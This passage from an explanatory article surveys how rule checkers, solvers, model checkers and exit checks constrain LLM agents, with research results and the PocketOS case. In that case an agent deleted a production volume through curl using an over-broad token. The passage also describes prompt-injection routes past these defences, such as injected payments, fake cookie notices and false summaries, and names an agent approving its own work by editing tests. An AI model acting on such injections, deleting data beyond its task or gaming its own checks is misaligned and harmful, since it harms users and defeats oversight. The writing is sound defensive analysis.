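Developers can also add a check to an ordinary agent that plans one step at a time. In AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in 2025, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For PocketOS, any request to delete a volume could trigger a rule that consults the user unless someone has confirmed that the volume is for staging. In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions. The ones it missed show that rules can always work as written and still not cover every danger.

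Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and that specify what happens when a call is forbidden. A rule might allow payments only to a list of known payees. The model can keep adapting its plan as results come in, which may be why Progent completed twice as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. However, at least 20 attacks succeeded against it. A rule on payees doesn't check whether the user or an attacker requested the payment, so an injected request to pay a listed payee would pass.

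A solver goes further than a check because it constructs a plan that obeys the rules instead of rejecting one that doesn't. *SafeRun*, the planner for runners, used a solver to reach its 100% safety score across five language models. CodeAct, in which a model writes code to carry out its task, averaged 97.6%, and a third method, "PE" (presumably prompt engineering), averaged 79.1%.

The gap between 97.6% and 100% matters more with repeated use. Suppose the score were the share of training plans that are safe and errors were independent. A runner who received a new plan every week for a year would then have a 72% chance (1 − 0.976⁵²) of getting at least one unsafe plan. If the solver enforces hard limits, no plan will break them, however many the runner requests. The limits don't protect a runner who forgets to mention an injury, or whose description of it the model misinterprets.

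### Allowed steps in a harmful order

A plan can do harm even if each step is acceptable on its own. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts. It may disconnect a computer from the network, but it should first confirm which computer is affected and get approval. It may open an incident ticket, but must eventually close it.

The CaMeLoT system checks the whole program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of the possible states and the steps between them, including both outcomes of every branch, and marks which values come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a tool that examines all paths through the map, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the privileged model and asks it to repair the plan.

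The researchers wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. They compared CaMeLoT with a simplified CaMeL that checked only whether a call used untrusted data. The middle column below covers a third kind of check, which they didn't test. This check records earlier calls and can block the next one.

| Rule | Simplified CaMeL | Check that remembers earlier calls | CaMeLoT |
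|---|---|---|---|
| Don't block a network address that comes from untrusted data | Caught | Would catch | Caught |
| Confirm the computer before disconnecting it | Missed | Would catch | Caught |
| Get approval before any drastic action | Missed | Would catch | Caught |
| Open a ticket before any drastic action | Missed | Would catch | Caught |
| Don't disconnect a computer immediately after scanning attachments | Missed | Would catch | Caught |
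| Disconnect the computer at some point | Missed | Would miss | Caught |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | Missed | Would miss | Caught |

The researchers chose these rules to go beyond CaMeL's usual policies, so we can't infer much from CaMeL's single success about how often it would fail in practice. A more basic limit, shown in the last two rows, is that a check that can only block actions can't make a missing action happen. To detect a missing step, the checker needs the complete plan in advance, which an agent that chooses one action at a time doesn't have.

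CaMeLoT also rejected four bad plans that a model wrote. In one test, the user said that a colleague had phoned about a suspicious computer and told the agent to skip the approval, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a plan without the necessary checks. The rules therefore limited both what the model could plan and what the user could make the agent do.

CaMeLoT checks plans before they run, and it can reject safe ones because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times. It could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, since some facts aren't known until the program runs. Developers therefore still need CaMeL's check at each call.

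Limits on amounts need memory too, since an agent can split a large share sale into orders that each stay under the limit. A rule that caps the daily total has to store a running total and add each order to it. If two orders arrive at once, the system must check the first and update the total before checking the second, or both could pass against the same old total.

### Facts the check can't see

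The request to delete PocketOS's volume identified it by a string of letters and digits and did not indicate that it held production data. A rule against deleting production volumes would have worked only if the check had looked up the identifier in a reliable record. The agent also sent the request with curl, a general-purpose command for contacting web services, so a rule that listed deletion tools by name would have missed it.

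Even careful data tracking can miss that one value depends on another. Suppose a program sends a file to Alice if the notes contain a certain word, and to Carol otherwise. The privileged model wrote both names, so each looks trustworthy, but whoever wrote the notes decides which person gets the file. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and that their own system has the same weakness.

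An attacker can exploit branches like these without adding a step to the program. The privileged model has to prepare for many situations, so its program may contain actions that are right in one situation and wrong in another. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, which an agent would normally click away. The agent stays within its program, but the program acts on a false description of the screen. A defence that checked the web page's code recognised the imitation when the code labelled it as an advertisement, but failed when the attacker changed the label.

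Some harmful actions are possible without any deception about the facts, because the rules allow them. Railway offers agents a separate connection with a fixed list of tools. The list rules out unlisted actions, but if it includes a tool for changing settings, the agent can still choose a bad setting. Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" therefore holds only for unlisted actions. Similarly, a hidden instruction may cause CaMeL's quarantined model to write a false summary, which the program may then send to a permitted recipient.

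Tighter rules would catch more of these cases, but someone has to write and maintain them. Systems often handle uncertain cases by asking the user, but CaMeL's developers admit that people who receive too many requests may start approving everything without reading it.

### Free variation before a fixed exit

Checking every action can be unnecessary when the agent can't yet affect the thing it is working on. Mandl and colleagues would check only the result as it leaves the agent's bounded region. Their example is a coding agent that adds a check for invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers) to a payment service.

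Before the agent starts, the developers set seven fixed exit conditions. The service must reject invalid IBANs with a particular error code, and all existing tests must still pass. The agent may not add unapproved libraries, change the public interface, introduce new security warnings of medium or higher severity, or edit files outside the payments folder. It also may not change the tests for the new feature, because it could then approve its own work.

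Mandl and colleagues describe three imagined runs. The first and third produce different code, but both meet all seven conditions, so either result can go into the product. The second uses an unapproved library, so the exit check rejects it even though the code may work. The developers don't need identical code from each run, which makes this approach practical with models that have no deterministic mode.

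In the same example, the rules don't specify whether the service should accept IBANs in lower-case letters. One version accepts them and another doesn't, yet both pass every condition. The exit check is deterministic, but whether a customer's payment goes through depends on which version the model happened to write. Developers can add a condition once they notice the gap, but the existing check won't alert them to it.

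An exit check also works only if nothing important happens before the exit. A coding agent can edit a separate copy of the code without affecting customers. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works this way and can't merge its own changes into the main version. PocketOS's agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, but its token let it delete the production database immediately, so reviewing its finished work couldn't have prevented the deletion.

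Mandl and colleagues therefore choose the check based on how easily people can verify a result and reverse its effects. An agent can be allowed a wide range of actions when the work is reversible and tests can verify it. If an action is irreversible but easy to verify, the check has to come before the action. For irreversible actions that are hard to verify, they recommend requiring a person's approval or not using a language model. Railway's 48-hour delay makes deletions reversible if somebody notices them in that time.

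The proposal is still conceptual, and Mandl and colleagues haven't measured whether it reduces errors or how much work the checks add. They note that some coding tools let a second model decide whether to approve an action. The exit check then varies as well, and they don't settle when such a check is still reliable.
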